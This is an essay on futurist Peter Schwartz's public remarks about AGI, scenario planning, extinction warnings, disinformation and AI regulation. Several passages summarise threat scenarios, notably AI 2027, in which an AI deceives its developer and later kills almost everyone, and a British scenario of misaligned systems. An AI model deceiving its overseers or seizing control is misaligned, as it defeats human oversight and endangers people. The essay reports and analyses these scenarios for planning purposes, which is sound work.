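# Peter Schwartz's public talks and interviews on AGI, AI risk and the future

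## Who Peter Schwartz is and how he handles uncertainty

Peter Schwartz (born 1946) is an American futurist and business executive. He made his name in scenario planning, which means preparing for several plausible futures and testing decisions against each, instead of forecasting one. He trained as an aeronautical engineer and in 1972 joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, then one of the main American centres of AI research. From 1982 to 1986 he headed scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in London. In 1988 he and several friends founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that did scenario work for companies and governments. He chaired it until 2011, when he moved to the software company Salesforce, where he is chief futures officer. He also sits on the board of the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes thinking on a scale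 of centuries.

His public remarks on AI deal with how far the technology will go, which of its dangers matter and what it will do to jobs. Most of them are optimistic. Schwartz (2003) explained his optimism in *The Art Of The Really Long View*, a talk for the foundation. His parents survived the concentration camps and he was born in a refugee camp in Germany, and he said that after such a start it is hard not to see life as progress.

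He also has a commercial interest in the subject. Salesforce sells AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions as well as producing text. Schwartz works directly for its chief executive, Marc Benioff, and said in *AI, Uncertainty, and the Future of Work*, an episode of the Inside CVC podcast, that Benioff is the only reason he still works. When the host asked what people who lead innovation portfolios should stop doing, Schwartz chose to talk about his boss and could think of nothing for Benioff to stop doing. Salesforce also published part of the record of Schwartz's talks and interviews, including a session at its Dreamforce conference where he marvelled at how fast the company had turned a research idea into Agentforce, its agent product, and advised business leaders to build an agent. His interest in AI predates his job by decades, and on the podcast he corrected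 an exaggerated version of Benioff's claim about how much of the company's work AI does. Still, his remarks that undercut the sales pitch deserve more weight than his praise of agents.

### The appearances

- 12 December 2003: the Long Now seminar in San Francisco. AI gets only a passing mention. A full transcript exists, but it is so full of misheard words that paraphrase is safer than quotation.
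- Summer 2023: an interview for a magazine of the polling company Ipsos, which Carmichael, in *How AI can reduce the friction in work and life*, published as a short question-and-answer piece. The poll results for the same issue, in Ipsos' *What the Future* (2023), carry the date 31 July.
- September 2024: the Dreamforce session with Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist. Asseo, in *The State of AI*, chaired it and edited the conversation for publication, so the text is not a full transcript.
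- May 2025: a visit to Singapore. ATxSG, the organiser of the ATxSummit technology conference, listed a session called "The Future in Sight with Peter Schwartz". On 28 May he also spoke at a chamber of commerce event, described in SICC's *2050* (2025), and he gave an interview to *The Straits Times*, where Khanna (2025), in *2025 could be the year when AI agents take wing, says futurist*, called him a champion of "agentic AI".
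- Summer 2025: the Inside CVC podcast with Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of Salesforce who now runs the AI company You.com. A full machine transcript exists. Schwartz said that he would turn 79 the following month, which fixes the season.
- Probably 2026: a second ATxSummit conversation, ATxSG's *Are You The Last Leader To Manage Humans Alone?*. The 2025 summit billed him under a different title, hence the later date.

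The 2003 seminar and the 2025 podcast are the best evidence of what he thinks, because both transcripts include his hesitations and digressions. The conference listings show little more than that he was still speaking on the subject.

### How scenario planning works

Schwartz usually introduces scenario planning by describing what goes wrong without it. In *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, he told a Long Now audience that most organisations project the present forward and then shade the result up or down by 10%. His example is IBM, which in 1980 forecast that the personal computer would sell 241,683 units over five years. The right answer, he said, was 25 million. Shading the forecast up by 10% would have given about 266,000, still too low by a factor of more than 90. By his account, nine men made the decision, and because the market looked so small, IBM took its chip from Intel and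 its operating system from Bill Gates. The forecast was wrong because nobody in the room could picture a world in which people wanted such a machine, not because of IBM's arithmetic.

In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), his best-known book, Schwartz broke the alternative into eight steps. The example below illustrates them. Its grid is not his own, but it draws on what he told Asseo at Dreamforce about the questions business leaders were asking him. They wanted to know how quickly the technology would develop, how quickly companies would deploy it successfully, what the consequences would be, and what regulation would come. The head of a large bank had told him that morning that the bank was keen on AI but needed its regulators' approval before doing almost anything with it.

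The first step is to choose a focal question, which is about a decision somebody has to make. Suppose a bank must decide this year whether to close its telephone service centre and hand all customer queries to AI agents under a three-year contract. "What is the future of AI?" would be useless as a focal question, because no answer to it would settle whether the bank should sign the contract.

The second step is to list the factors close to the decision, such as wages, complaint rates and the terms on which the bank could leave the contract. The third is to list the broader driving forces that affect those factors, including those raised by the Dreamforce questions. Some forces, such as the age of the bank's customers, are almost fully predictable over three years and stay the same in every scenario.

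The fourth step ranks the forces by how much they matter to the decision and by how uncertain they are. Those that rank high on both are the critical uncertainties. For this bank, the speed of the technology probably ranks lower than one might expect, because existing agents can already handle a balance enquiry. More depends on whether the agents work inside the bank's own systems and whether the regulator lets them. A chip manufacturer would be right to rank the same forces differently.

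In the fifth step, the planner chooses the scenario logics, usually by taking the two leading uncertainties, giving each two outcomes and crossing them. Schwartz had described the two extremes of this grid in conversation, saying that rules on personal data might settle quickly and smoothly, or that AI deployments might go through a downturn as companies tried things and some of them failed. In the sixth step, the planner turns each combination into a story with causes. In the second row of the table, for example, an embarrassing failure at a rival bank in the first year leads the regulator to demand that a person check every transaction. In the seventh step, the planner works out how the decision would fare in each story. The figures are invented and show the bank's gain or loss over three years, in millions of dollars, compared with changing nothing.

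| Future | Close the centre now | Move routine calls only, on one-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work, approval comes quickly | +30 | +15 |
| Agents work, approval takes two years | −10 | +2 |
| Agents often fail, rules are loose | −20 | −2 |
| Agents often fail, rules tighten | −25 | −3 |

Closing the centre is the better choice in one future and much the worse in the other three. The cautious plan gives up half of the best outcome but never loses much. The useful result of such a session is often an option that nobody had thought of beforehand. Here it might be a three-year contract that starts only once the regulator approves, which would avoid most of the loss in the second row but none of it in the third.

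The last step is to choose signposts, early signs of which future is arriving. The bank might track how long the regulator takes over its first approvals and what share of calls the agents have to pass to a person. According to the programme for the later ATxSG session, Salesforce's agents resolve nearly 74% of the company's support cases by themselves, but results from a software vendor's own help desk are weak evidence of how agents would perform at a bank.

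The format remains popular. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) plotted trajectories for business leaders at the Wharton School in November 2026.

### Holding a futurist to account

Near the end of the 2003 seminar, an audience member asked how we can hold futurists accountable. Schwartz first admitted that he and a co-author were now embarrassed by a book of their early work, probably *Seven Tomorrows* (1982). He then proposed judging him by whether what he had said held up and whether it led anybody to do something better. Getting the future right was not the measure. He said that is easy for anyone who works with several scenarios, as he does, and that the hard part is getting people to act.

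Schwartz still held this position in 2025, when, according to SICC, he told executives at the Singapore event that the aim is to prepare for the future, not to predict it. In the talk that included the IBM story, he said that if a chief executive ignored brilliant scenarios, the consultants had failed, because their job was to change the executive's mind.

The obvious objection is that a method without probabilities cannot be scored. One common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance gets a penalty of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and over a few hundred forecasts the average separates good judges from bad ones. A planner who describes four futures without probabilities can't be scored this way, and if the four cover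 most of the possibilities, one of them will look prescient whatever happens.

A decision still depends on probabilities even if nobody states them. In the bank example, if the three bad futures are equally likely, the table's figures show that closing the centre beats the cautious plan only when the chance of the good future is above about 54%. A manager who signs the long contract is betting that the chance is that high, whether or not anyone has written the number down, but writing it down would have let colleagues argue with it.

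Schwartz's 2003 answer meets part of this. If the purpose is to improve decisions, then the decisions are the right thing to examine, and a forecaster with an excellent Brier score helps no one if nobody listens. In his book he also gives a practical reason for leaving out probabilities, which is that managers who see them tend to plan for the most likely scenario and forget the rest. That seems a fair description of how managers behave. But his test is much harder to apply than the one it replaces. To know that a company decided better, one has to know what it would have decided without the exercise and separate good judgement from luck. A firm could record its intended decision before the scenario work and compare it with the decision afterwards, across many cases. Schwartz did not propose anything like this that evening, and without it the evidence for the method's value comes mainly from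 consultants and the clients who paid them.

His own career is also evidence against the claim that being right is the easy part. He has called a Global Business Network meeting on Mexico perhaps the firm's lowest point. The group produced three scenarios for the country, one good, one better and one best, and two weeks later the peso collapsed. Schwartz blames a lack of diversity in the room, and says the same of every other time he has been wrong. That is plausible, though such an explanation can always be found afterwards. The episode does show that a set of scenarios can miss what happens entirely, so covering the range of possible futures takes skill and can be checked after all.

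*The Long Boom*, Schwartz and Peter Leyden's 1997 cover story for *Wired*, is harder to judge. Its headline promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment, and Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022) notes that people have since made fun of it. But the *Wired* story also listed darker possibilities, including a new cold war between the United States and China and climate-related trouble in the food supply. Schwartz and Leyden didn't say how likely the boom or the darker possibilities were, so there is no way to settle whether they were right.

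Schwartz sometimes leans towards one outcome, and those forecasts can be checked. In 2003 he thought global warming was more likely to tip into abrupt cooling than to simply continue, though he admitted he was not sure. So far the world has kept warming. One miss over two decades proves little about a slow process, but forecasts like this could be used to build a track record.

A subtler problem with judging scenarios by their influence is that people have to find them believable, and the believable future is not always the likely one. Schwartz gave an example that same evening, when asked about genetic engineering. He had worked on the film *Minority Report*, set around 2050, and the advisers deliberately left out nearly all the advances in biology that they expected, because audiences would have found them too strange and thought about nothing else. He called the result quite unrealistic.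 That matters little in a film, but a planner who wants a board to act is under the same pressure to leave things out, and the strangest scenarios are the most likely to be cut.

### A time of large uncertainty

By 2025 he thought the need for scenarios was greater than usual. He said on Inside CVC that the world was at "one of these moments of historically large uncertainty", citing geopolitics, the climate, what he called geoeconomics, and technology. He called AI the largest technological change of his lifetime and said its pace was a source of uncertainty, because nobody knew how quickly societies, regulations, organisations and skills would adapt. He estimated that there were about 100,000 AI startups, but immediately added that he did not really know the number.

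"Historically large" is a strong phrase for a man born the year after the Second World War ended, and he offered no measure for it. Not every item is new, since in 2003 he had already called climate change probably the biggest crisis in the near future. His stronger point is that these things are changing at the same time. A bank can study regulation by assuming nothing else changes, but not if a trade war might cut off its supplier or a new AI model might make its contract obsolete.

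If he is right about that, his favourite tool becomes harder to use. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each make four futures, which a board can keep in mind, but four uncertainties make sixteen, which is too many. The planner has to drop or combine some, and the choice of what to drop then matters more than anything done afterwards. Schwartz's remedy, as far as he has one, is to bring in people who disagree about what matters, a lesson he took from Mexico.

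He was more confident about people than about institutions. When the podcast's host asked whether people could keep up with so much change, he answered that they are remarkably adaptive, and pointed to how differently his parents' generation had lived. A few minutes earlier he had said that the adaptation of skills was wide open. Both can be true, since his answer to the host concerns whether people eventually adapt and the earlier remark concerns how quickly they do, which a company signing a three-year contract has to take into account.

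## How far and how fast he expects AI to advance

Schwartz mentioned AI in about one sentence of the 2003 seminar, which looked centuries ahead. He was discussing how much people would have to learn. As an engineering student he had used slide rules and punch cards and taken no biology. A National Academy of Engineering commission he sat on had since concluded that an engineer in 2020 would need the life sciences as well as computing, and he expected the list to keep growing. He said this did not worry him because, luckily, AIs would take care of much of the learning.

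He then named five questions in science and technology that he thought would shape the long-term future:

1. Will people gain full control of matter, energy and biology? He guessed that they would, within a few centuries.
2. How does the climate change, over both short and long periods?
3. How far can people extend their lives? He took the current limit to be about 120 years and wondered about 200, or immortality.
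4. What cheap, clean energy can replace oil, gas and coal? He doubted that solar, wind or nuclear power could do it.
5. Will space flight become cheap enough for people to live beyond the Earth?

AI is not on the list, though he expected computing to keep advancing. He compared the personal computer to a horse and cart, with the car and the jet still to come. The list covered problems for which humanity lacked ideas, and he seems to have regarded AI as a tool that would arrive anyway. The extra intelligence he foresaw was human. When an audience member asked whether people could re-engineer themselves to have better ideas, he talked about memory drugs, which he thought were close, and about eyes and ears with a wider range.

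Schwartz didn't discuss machines that could have ideas of their own, which is a significant omission because the talk was about how ideas drive history. He traced new ideas to earlier ideas, unsolved problems, new instruments and flashes of individual insight, an account that such machines would have challenged.

### Why he thinks earlier AI failed

By 2003 Schwartz had watched AI fall short of expectations for three decades. He told Asseo at Dreamforce in 2024 that when he joined the discussions at SRI, around 1972, the plan was to understand how the brain works and then build computer models of it. The brain proved much harder to understand than anyone had expected, and the late 1970s brought the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest dried up. In the mid-1980s his friend Danny Hillis tried again with parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, but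 his company, Thinking Machines, also failed. In Schwartz's account, progress came when researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s turned to mathematics that wasn't based on a model of the mind, so they were no longer limited by what they knew about the brain.

The real history is more complicated, because much early AI had nothing to do with modelling the brain, while the neural networks inside today's large language models (LLMs) descend from simplified models of brain cells. SRI's own best-known project, a wheeled robot called Shakey, planned its movements using formal logic. Savarese, the Salesforce scientist on stage with Schwartz, gave an account closer to this history. He said the statistical models he used as a student needed people to prepare the data by hand. Neural networks, which had been popular decades earlier, came back around 2010 because they could take in raw data. Later designs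 didn't need human labels either, so developers could train them on billions of fragments of text.

The method that succeeded was loosely inspired by the brain, but Schwartz is still right that engineers made it work without first finding out how the brain works. If understanding the brain isn't a precondition for AGI, slow progress in neuroscience is no reason to expect AGI to arrive late. Hillis was also right to bet on parallel computing, which gives the chips that train LLMs their speed.

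### The assistant, from 2016

Schwartz said on Inside CVC that around 2016 he started pressing Salesforce's researchers, "in a fairly aggressive way", to build an AI assistant that would work alongside people on almost anything they needed to do. Richard Socher's team was working on image recognition, which came first because an assistant has to make sense of what it sees.

Some evidence from the time supports the story, though Schwartz might well remember himself as early because his company now sells such assistants. Salesforce advertised a video of him from the World Economic Forum meeting in Davos in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT, as being about how intelligence would soon detect the services a person was looking for and offer them at the moment of need. Socher also recalled showing an agent on stage at Dreamforce in 2018 that could take a phone call and replace an order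 or change an address. The idea was not rare, as Apple had put Siri on its phones in 2011. Schwartz deserves credit for seeing early that it would matter to business software, and perhaps for his persistence.

In the summer of 2023 he told Carmichael that everybody now had a smart research assistant and would "soon" have a smart executive assistant too. Salesforce launched its agent product about a year later.

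### What he and Savarese meant by AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence*, a Salesforce article Schwartz wrote with Savarese, is the fullest statement on AGI under his name. Salesforce's Indian site dates it to 18 January 2024, about fourteen months after ChatGPT appeared.

They described AGI as human mental abilities, including learning, conversing, planning and working across many fields, combined with the speed, memory, reliability and scale of high-performance computing. This definition is demanding because it excludes a system that matches a person in every field but is slow or erratic. Any system that met it would outperform every human from the start. They thought the best LLMs of the time were still a significant distance from AGI.

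The paper has two authors, and nobody outside Salesforce can say for certain who contributed what. Some passages sound like Schwartz. The wish to take "friction" out of life recurs in his interviews, and the suggestion that brains and AGIs might one day merge into a new species resembles his 2003 prediction that several human species would exist before the end of this century. The technical part sounds more like Savarese, who spent years at Stanford teaching robots to perceive the world. It lists four abilities that LLMs lacked, and Schwartz did not repeat the list at Dreamforce or on the podcast. He put his name to this analysis, but it may not be his own.

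The list also fits poorly with his account of the field's history. At Dreamforce he blamed early AI's failure on the attempt to copy the brain. Eight months earlier, he and Savarese had judged how far off AGI was by how people learn, sympathise and handle a kitchen knife. If machines can get the same results another way, the four gaps describe how humans do things and not necessarily what a machine needs, so it makes sense to judge machines on each gap by their results.

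### Testing the four gaps

The first gap is learning in real time. A person can learn something permanently from a single conversation, whereas an LLM was largely limited to its training data, and correcting it required expensive retraining. Developers have mostly worked around this. Savarese told Asseo that Salesforce's agents had a memory of past conversations and a retrieval system that fetched documents when an agent needed them. If a customer tells the bank's agent that she has moved, the agent can store a note and read it the next time she calls. This doesn't change the underlying model, but that hardly matters for remembering an address.

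This gap matters more for skills. A clerk who handles a thousand complaints gets better at handling them in ways nobody could write down in a note. Researchers call this ability continual learning, and they have long struggled to give it to models because training a network on new material tends to damage what it already knew. Notes and retrieval have made the gap much less of a problem but haven't closed it.

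The second is choosing what to learn. Schwartz and Savarese compared an LLM to a student at the mercy of the teacher, and AGI to an ambitious adult who notices a mistake or a confusion and goes looking for the answer. Agents now do some of this. An agent that lacks a fact can decide what to search for and when to stop, but it does so to finish a task that somebody else has set. On the podcast in 2025, Socher said no one had even tackled goal setting with AI yet. The line between finishing a set task and choosing what to learn is less clear now that AI helps with AI research, and so has some part in deciding what the next model learns.

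The third gap, modelling other minds, is the hardest to judge. Their examples were guessing what the driver in the next lane will do, what a customer needs and what a rival is planning. They called LLMs "only accidentally empathetic". The driving example was already out of date when the article came out, because Waymo's driverless taxis were predicting the moves of human drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix, though not with a chatbot. For conversation, whether people feel understood is an unreliable test because, as the article itself notes, people grew attached to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that understood nothing. A better test would be whether a system can predict what a particular person will believe or do next, especially when that person lacks a fact that the system has.

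The fourth gap, embodiment, means engaging with the world through something like human senses. Their example was learning a better way to cut a vegetable, which draws on the feel of the skin, worry about the blade and a sense of how hard to press. They called this "a major chasm", though engineers had already made some progress on it. In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a model that turned camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements. It could pick out objects it had never handled, but it could only make movements like those in its robot training data, so it would not have discovered a better way to cut.

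Savarese's own remarks at Dreamforce suggest the physical gap may be narrower than the article implied. He said a robot making an omelette and an agent booking a trip face very similar problems, because both need a memory, a plan and a backup plan in case the eggs or the flight can't be found. The robot also needs touch and sight.

The definition of AGI includes reliability, one of the qualities AGI was supposed to take from computers, but the list of gaps leaves it out. Yet an LLM can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, or change its answer when somebody rewords the question. Small error rates compound in agents, which work in many steps. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 97% of the time will finish only about 54% of its tasks if the errors are independent and it never catches one. A bank would want to know the actual figure, which should be higher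 because good agents catch some of their errors.

### Dates for products, none for AGI

Schwartz sometimes puts a date on a forecast. In Singapore he told Khanna that 2025 would be the breakout year for AI agents, and that service centres would come first, with agents able to handle 80% to 90% of calls. The year looks a little early, since Morgan and Semjonova wrote later in 2025, in *Why Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Isn’t Buying the AGI Buzz*, that large companies were adopting Salesforce's own agents slowly. The 80% to 90% estimate also looks a little high beside the 74% figure for support cases in ATxSG's later programme, though support cases are not quite the same as calls.

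He gave no year or probability for AGI in the 2003 talk, the Ipsos interview, the article with Savarese, the Dreamforce session or the Inside CVC podcast. He may have given one in a talk that survives only as a recording or a programme note.

Some of his remarks suggest that he doesn't expect AGI soon. At Dreamforce he said that agents would need human intervention "for quite some time". On the podcast he listed creativity among the uniquely human abilities that would create new kinds of work in the near future. Yet in the article he and Savarese had imagined AGI inventing a film sequel on request. He may never have fully shared the article's view of machine creativity, but it seems more likely that he thinks AGI lies beyond the near future.

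His comparisons also suggest gradual change. He recalled that getting online once meant taking a telephone apart and attaching alligator clips, before the internet made it a matter of a couple of clicks, and he expects AI to get easier in the same way. O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond* divides the debate into two scenarios. In one, AGI is an "economic singularity", with systems that soon do most of the cognitive work humans do today. In the other, AI is a normal technology. Schwartz's comparison with getting online fits the second scenario, although the article's talk of new species fits the first.

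Other people are more willing to commit to dates. In September 2026 Dan Schulman, the chief executive of the phone company Verizon, said that he expected AGI within 18 months, or by about March 2028 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This revolution is happening in years, not decades*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes dates for several milestones on the way to AGI and beyond. In its best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027.

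AI has surprised sceptics before, which is a reason not to dismiss early dates for AGI as hype. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. About six weeks later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved roughly 25%. A jump on one test doesn't show when AGI will arrive, but anyone who had judged the pace of progress by the launch scores would have badly underestimated it.

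Schwartz has not committed himself to a pace of AI progress, so he can't be proved wrong about it. He has a decent defence, because forecast dates keep changing. The AI Futures Project has revised its timelines since *AI 2027* came out, and a company that had planned around the original dates would have had to rewrite its plans.

But a planner can use a date without giving a probability. Snyder set his four scenarios in 2030. The bank with the three-year contract also needs a date, because a contract signed today runs until late 2029, well after Schulman expects AGI. The bank ought to consider a future in which AGI arrives before the contract ends, however unlikely its board thinks that is. The futures Schwartz sketched at Dreamforce were about regulation and deployment, and did not include this one. His employer may have influenced this, since Benioff is sceptical about AGI, but that is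 a guess.

### Before and after LLMs

The arrival of LLMs raised Schwartz's expectations of AI. In 2003 he expected it to help people cope with too much knowledge. In the article with Savarese, he wrote that it might detect the first cancer cells as they divide, design new alloys and manage a city's traffic. He now saw AI as a source of new ideas, which he had once credited entirely to people. His sense of urgency grew too. By 2025 he ranked AI above every other technological change of his lifetime and said he had never seen innovation of such speed and scope.

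His picture of AI changed much less. On the podcast, he was amazed by AI that worked as a very good assistant. For a paper on energy that he was writing for Benioff, he gave a state's tables of supply and demand to three AI systems, asked each for a plan to switch to 100% renewable energy, and compared the answers, which were similar. This saved him two full days. He said he could have done the work himself, but no technology could have done it a few years earlier.

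The same personal assistant appears in his publicity. Salesforce's *What are the greatest opportunities AI will deliver in our future*, written for a Dreamforce video, promised an assistant that would take the friction out of life. The only sign of second thoughts is in the notice for the Ask More of AI podcast episode *From 'Minority Report' to Consumer Agents*, which said he would explain why leaders should design friction *into* experiences.

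The article presents even AGI as an "everyday AGI copilot" that does the shopping, plans a party and settles a quarrel with a friend. This fits badly with the second of the four gaps, because the AGI that Schwartz and Savarese described would decide for itself what to find out, driven largely by its own appreciation of knowledge. They did not explain why it would also keep doing the tasks its user assigned.

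## Extinction warnings, false information and regulation

Carmichael interviewed Schwartz in the summer of 2023. On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had joined others in the field in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Carmichael asked whether such alarms helped. Schwartz cited Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which he said had got people to think seriously about nuclear war and had contributed to arms control. He said pessimistic scenarios about the end of humanity were very different from those about a business: "They're not really planning scenarios. They're warnings".

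He did not elaborate, but the earlier bank example shows what he probably meant. If the bank's table had a row for a future in which AI kills everyone, the bank would lose everything in that row whether or not it closed its telephone centre. The board can therefore leave the row out without changing its decision. A warning, by contrast, is meant for people who could together prevent the disaster, and it succeeds if they do.

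This reasoning assumes that the planner's choice doesn't change how likely the disaster is. That is roughly true for a bank, but not for a company that trains the most advanced models or a government that can restrain such a company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe if it releases its model now, and values a future without one at 1,000 units. Releasing now is then worth 950 units. If a delay for safety work loses 10 units of value but cuts the chance to 3%, waiting is worth about 960. The catastrophe is equally bad under both choices, but waiting is better because it makes the catastrophe less likely. The distinction Schwartz drew therefore depends more on who is planning than on the size of the disaster. His employer, Salesforce, is somewhere in between, since it develops AI models and its venture arm had invested in Anthropic that same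 May.

Kahn is also an odd example of someone who only warned. He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military, and scenario planners count him among the founders of their method. One table in his book paired American death tolls, from 2 million to 160 million, with the years the economy would need to recover, from one to 100. He thought the differences were worth preparing for and argued for civil defence, so a good part of the book was planning done for a government. The book's contribution to arms control is hard to establish, and fear from the Cuban missile crisis contributed more obviously to the 1963 test ban treaty.

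### Planning for the worst case

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known attempt to do for AI what Schwartz said could not really be done. In it, the leading American company finds signs that its most capable AI has been deceiving it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the system. The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee carries on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone, and another in which it slows down and humanity survives. A government or laboratory can plan for a decision like the committee's, although nobody could plan for what follows the first ending.

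It is less clear whether this makes *AI 2027* a planning scenario. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, recommended reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win readers over to its writers' beliefs. The AI Futures Project said in an introduction, reprinted in BMann Consulting's *AI 2027*, that it was aiming for predictive accuracy and was not recommending anything. The group later called the work "a descriptive forecast" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which argues that many policy proposals fail once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they help.

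The group also built an exercise around the scenario, which comes closer to planning. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, eight to fourteen people spend four hours playing out events from April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The group has run it more than 30 times, and players have included congressional staff and researchers from the three big laboratories. Most games end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, and a few end in world war. These results are weak evidence of the real odds, because the organisers chose the starting position. Officials may still learn from them which decisions they would have to make in a hurry.

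A clearer case is *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel, which the group presents as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader commented under the post that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The objection is fair, and it makes Schwartz's warnings relevant, because a government will not follow such a plan until somebody has convinced it of the danger.

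Governments have also used a method much like Schwartz's. For the first version of the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), British officials chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extremes, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted the remaining 13 down to five. The new version has six uncertainties. In one of its five futures, called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work, and misaligned systems, which don't behave as people intended, pose severe risks. The office says that without government intervention AI could do serious and potentially existential harm. It left British policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against them. CFG's *AI Preparedness* took a similar approach for Europe, with twenty policy options and five futures that range from a plateau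 in AI progress to a takeoff.

The British scenarios are planning scenarios by any standard Schwartz has used, though Take-Off stops short of human extinction and none of them gives probabilities, which is also a weakness of his method. His remark is more defensible as advice to the business readers of an Ipsos magazine, but even they would miss a risk if they ignored the warnings. Governments frightened of extinction might restrict advanced AI long before anything terrible happened, as they do in *AI 2040*. The bank's table should therefore include the possibility that, halfway through its contract, its supplier is not allowed to use a newer model.

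### Catastrophes he has planned for

In his Long Now talk, twenty years before the Ipsos interview, Schwartz himself listed human extinction as a scenario. He gave four possibilities for the world's long-term population: 50 to 100 billion people, a few billion, about a million, and none. He included the last for completeness, and said that people could wipe themselves out within 10,000 years and that an asteroid could be the wildcard that wipes out everything else. This does not strictly contradict what he said in 2023, because he seems to have told the Long Now audience that the evening's exercise was not scenario planning.

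His work on asteroids is harder to reconcile with the distinction. The *Peter Schwartz* page of the B612 Foundation, which works on protecting the Earth from asteroids, lists him as chair of its board and as a script consultant on *Deep Impact*, a 1998 film about a comet on course for the Earth. Asteroid defence is planning in the ordinary sense. Astronomers search for dangerous objects, and in a 2022 deflection test NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

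Schwartz has also written a catastrophe scenario for a government. In October 2003, he and Doug Randall, a colleague at Global Business Network, completed a study for the Pentagon on how abrupt climate change would affect American security. They imagined a sudden cooling that led to famine and wars over food and water, said it was plausible though not the most likely outcome, and recommended that the government rehearse its response. The disaster fell well short of extinction but was far worse than a bad business outcome, and the Pentagon could act on the warning.

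Schwartz could reply that AI is a different kind of danger from an asteroid. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and agree on how an impact would kill people, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether their systems could kill everyone and how. People also make money from work that may bring the AI danger closer, which isn't true of asteroids. These differences make planning for AI harder, but they also mean that more depends on what people decide, which is when scenarios should be most useful. Extinction is the only outcome that leaves people no options, and in the 2003 talk Schwartz defined a better future as one with more options.

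### False information

Carmichael asked Schwartz what worried him most, and Schwartz named false information rather than extinction. He meant deliberate falsification, not "hallucinations", the unintended errors that an LLM makes. In an Ipsos survey of 1,120 American adults that June, 70% had a similar fear, that AI would manipulate the news without their being able to tell.

Schwartz returned to the subject two years later on Inside CVC, where he said fake information was very easy to produce, very hard to control and already having large consequences in politics. He said somebody might try to ruin the other guest, Socher, with a fake picture of him beating his wife, or might publish a fake picture of him making an impossible basketball shot. Schwartz wanted to reduce fakes meant to injure, like the first, but had no objection to AI-made images and stories as such.

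Courts could work with that line, because they already decide whether a false claim has damaged somebody's reputation. It works less well when a fake has no single victim. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The call harmed the election more than it harmed Biden. The federal communications regulator fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges the next year. Schwartz was right that this is hard to regulate.

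He also wanted a way to assure people that what they see is real. Detecting fakes is probably the wrong approach. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told Ipsos, in the same issue as his interview, that researchers had found detection could never become reliable because fakes improve so quickly. She preferred labeling both authentic and AI-made material. For instance, a camera can attach a signed record to a photograph, and software can later check whether anybody has altered the picture. Such a record can't prove that the scene wasn't staged, and once these records are common, people may distrust authentic pictures that lack one.

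AI makes lies far easier to produce, but much of the damage depends on people wanting to believe them, which is a harder problem. In 2003 Schwartz described a dinner with a French friend, the vice-chairman of one of France's largest companies, who told him that no aeroplane had hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 and that the CIA was responsible. A popular French book had made a similar case. Schwartz gave this as an example of a bad idea that was also a powerful one. His friend was educated and well travelled, had needed no AI forgery to convince him, and would probably have ignored a label confirming that a photograph was genuine.

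### What he would regulate

On the podcast, Schwartz proposed that developers be open about how they train their systems, what the algorithms are like and what the systems are for. He also wanted rules for particular uses with large consequences. He opposed regulating the inner mechanisms of AI because they are too complicated and the chance of a big mistake is too high. His call for openness about algorithms is in some tension with this, since algorithms are part of the mechanism, but he presumably meant that companies should disclose how a system works without the state telling them how to build it. For example, a bank's AI supplier would have to explain how it trained its agents, and the regulator would set rules for refusing a loan, but no law would prescribe the design of the network.

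Socher had just made the related argument that regulating intelligence as such, artificial or human, makes no sense, and that regulators should deal with its applications, as the American drug regulator does in medicine. He liked the American habit of letting people try things and sue when something goes wrong. Schwartz said he wanted to add to this, and his main addition was openness.

A good reason not to regulate the mechanisms is that they change faster than laws do. But if laws cover only uses, a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anybody puts it to a regulated use, for example while its developer is still testing it or after a thief has copied it. Regulators could therefore test how models behave before release, including whether they deceive their operators. They could do this without understanding the mechanisms, just as they can crash-test a car without knowing how to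 design one. Schwartz did not suggest this, though it would fit his principles.

### Europe, America and risk

Schwartz said in the same conversation that Europe was far behind in AI, that its regulation was already inhibiting development, and that its talent was leaving for the United States. He named no law, but the European Union's main one, the AI Act, resembles his own proposals more than his criticism suggests. Its strictest duties for permitted systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duties for high-risk uses had not taken effect when he spoke, so any harm they had done by then came from companies anticipating them. He seems to object more to how much Europe regulates, and how early, than to the kind of regulation.

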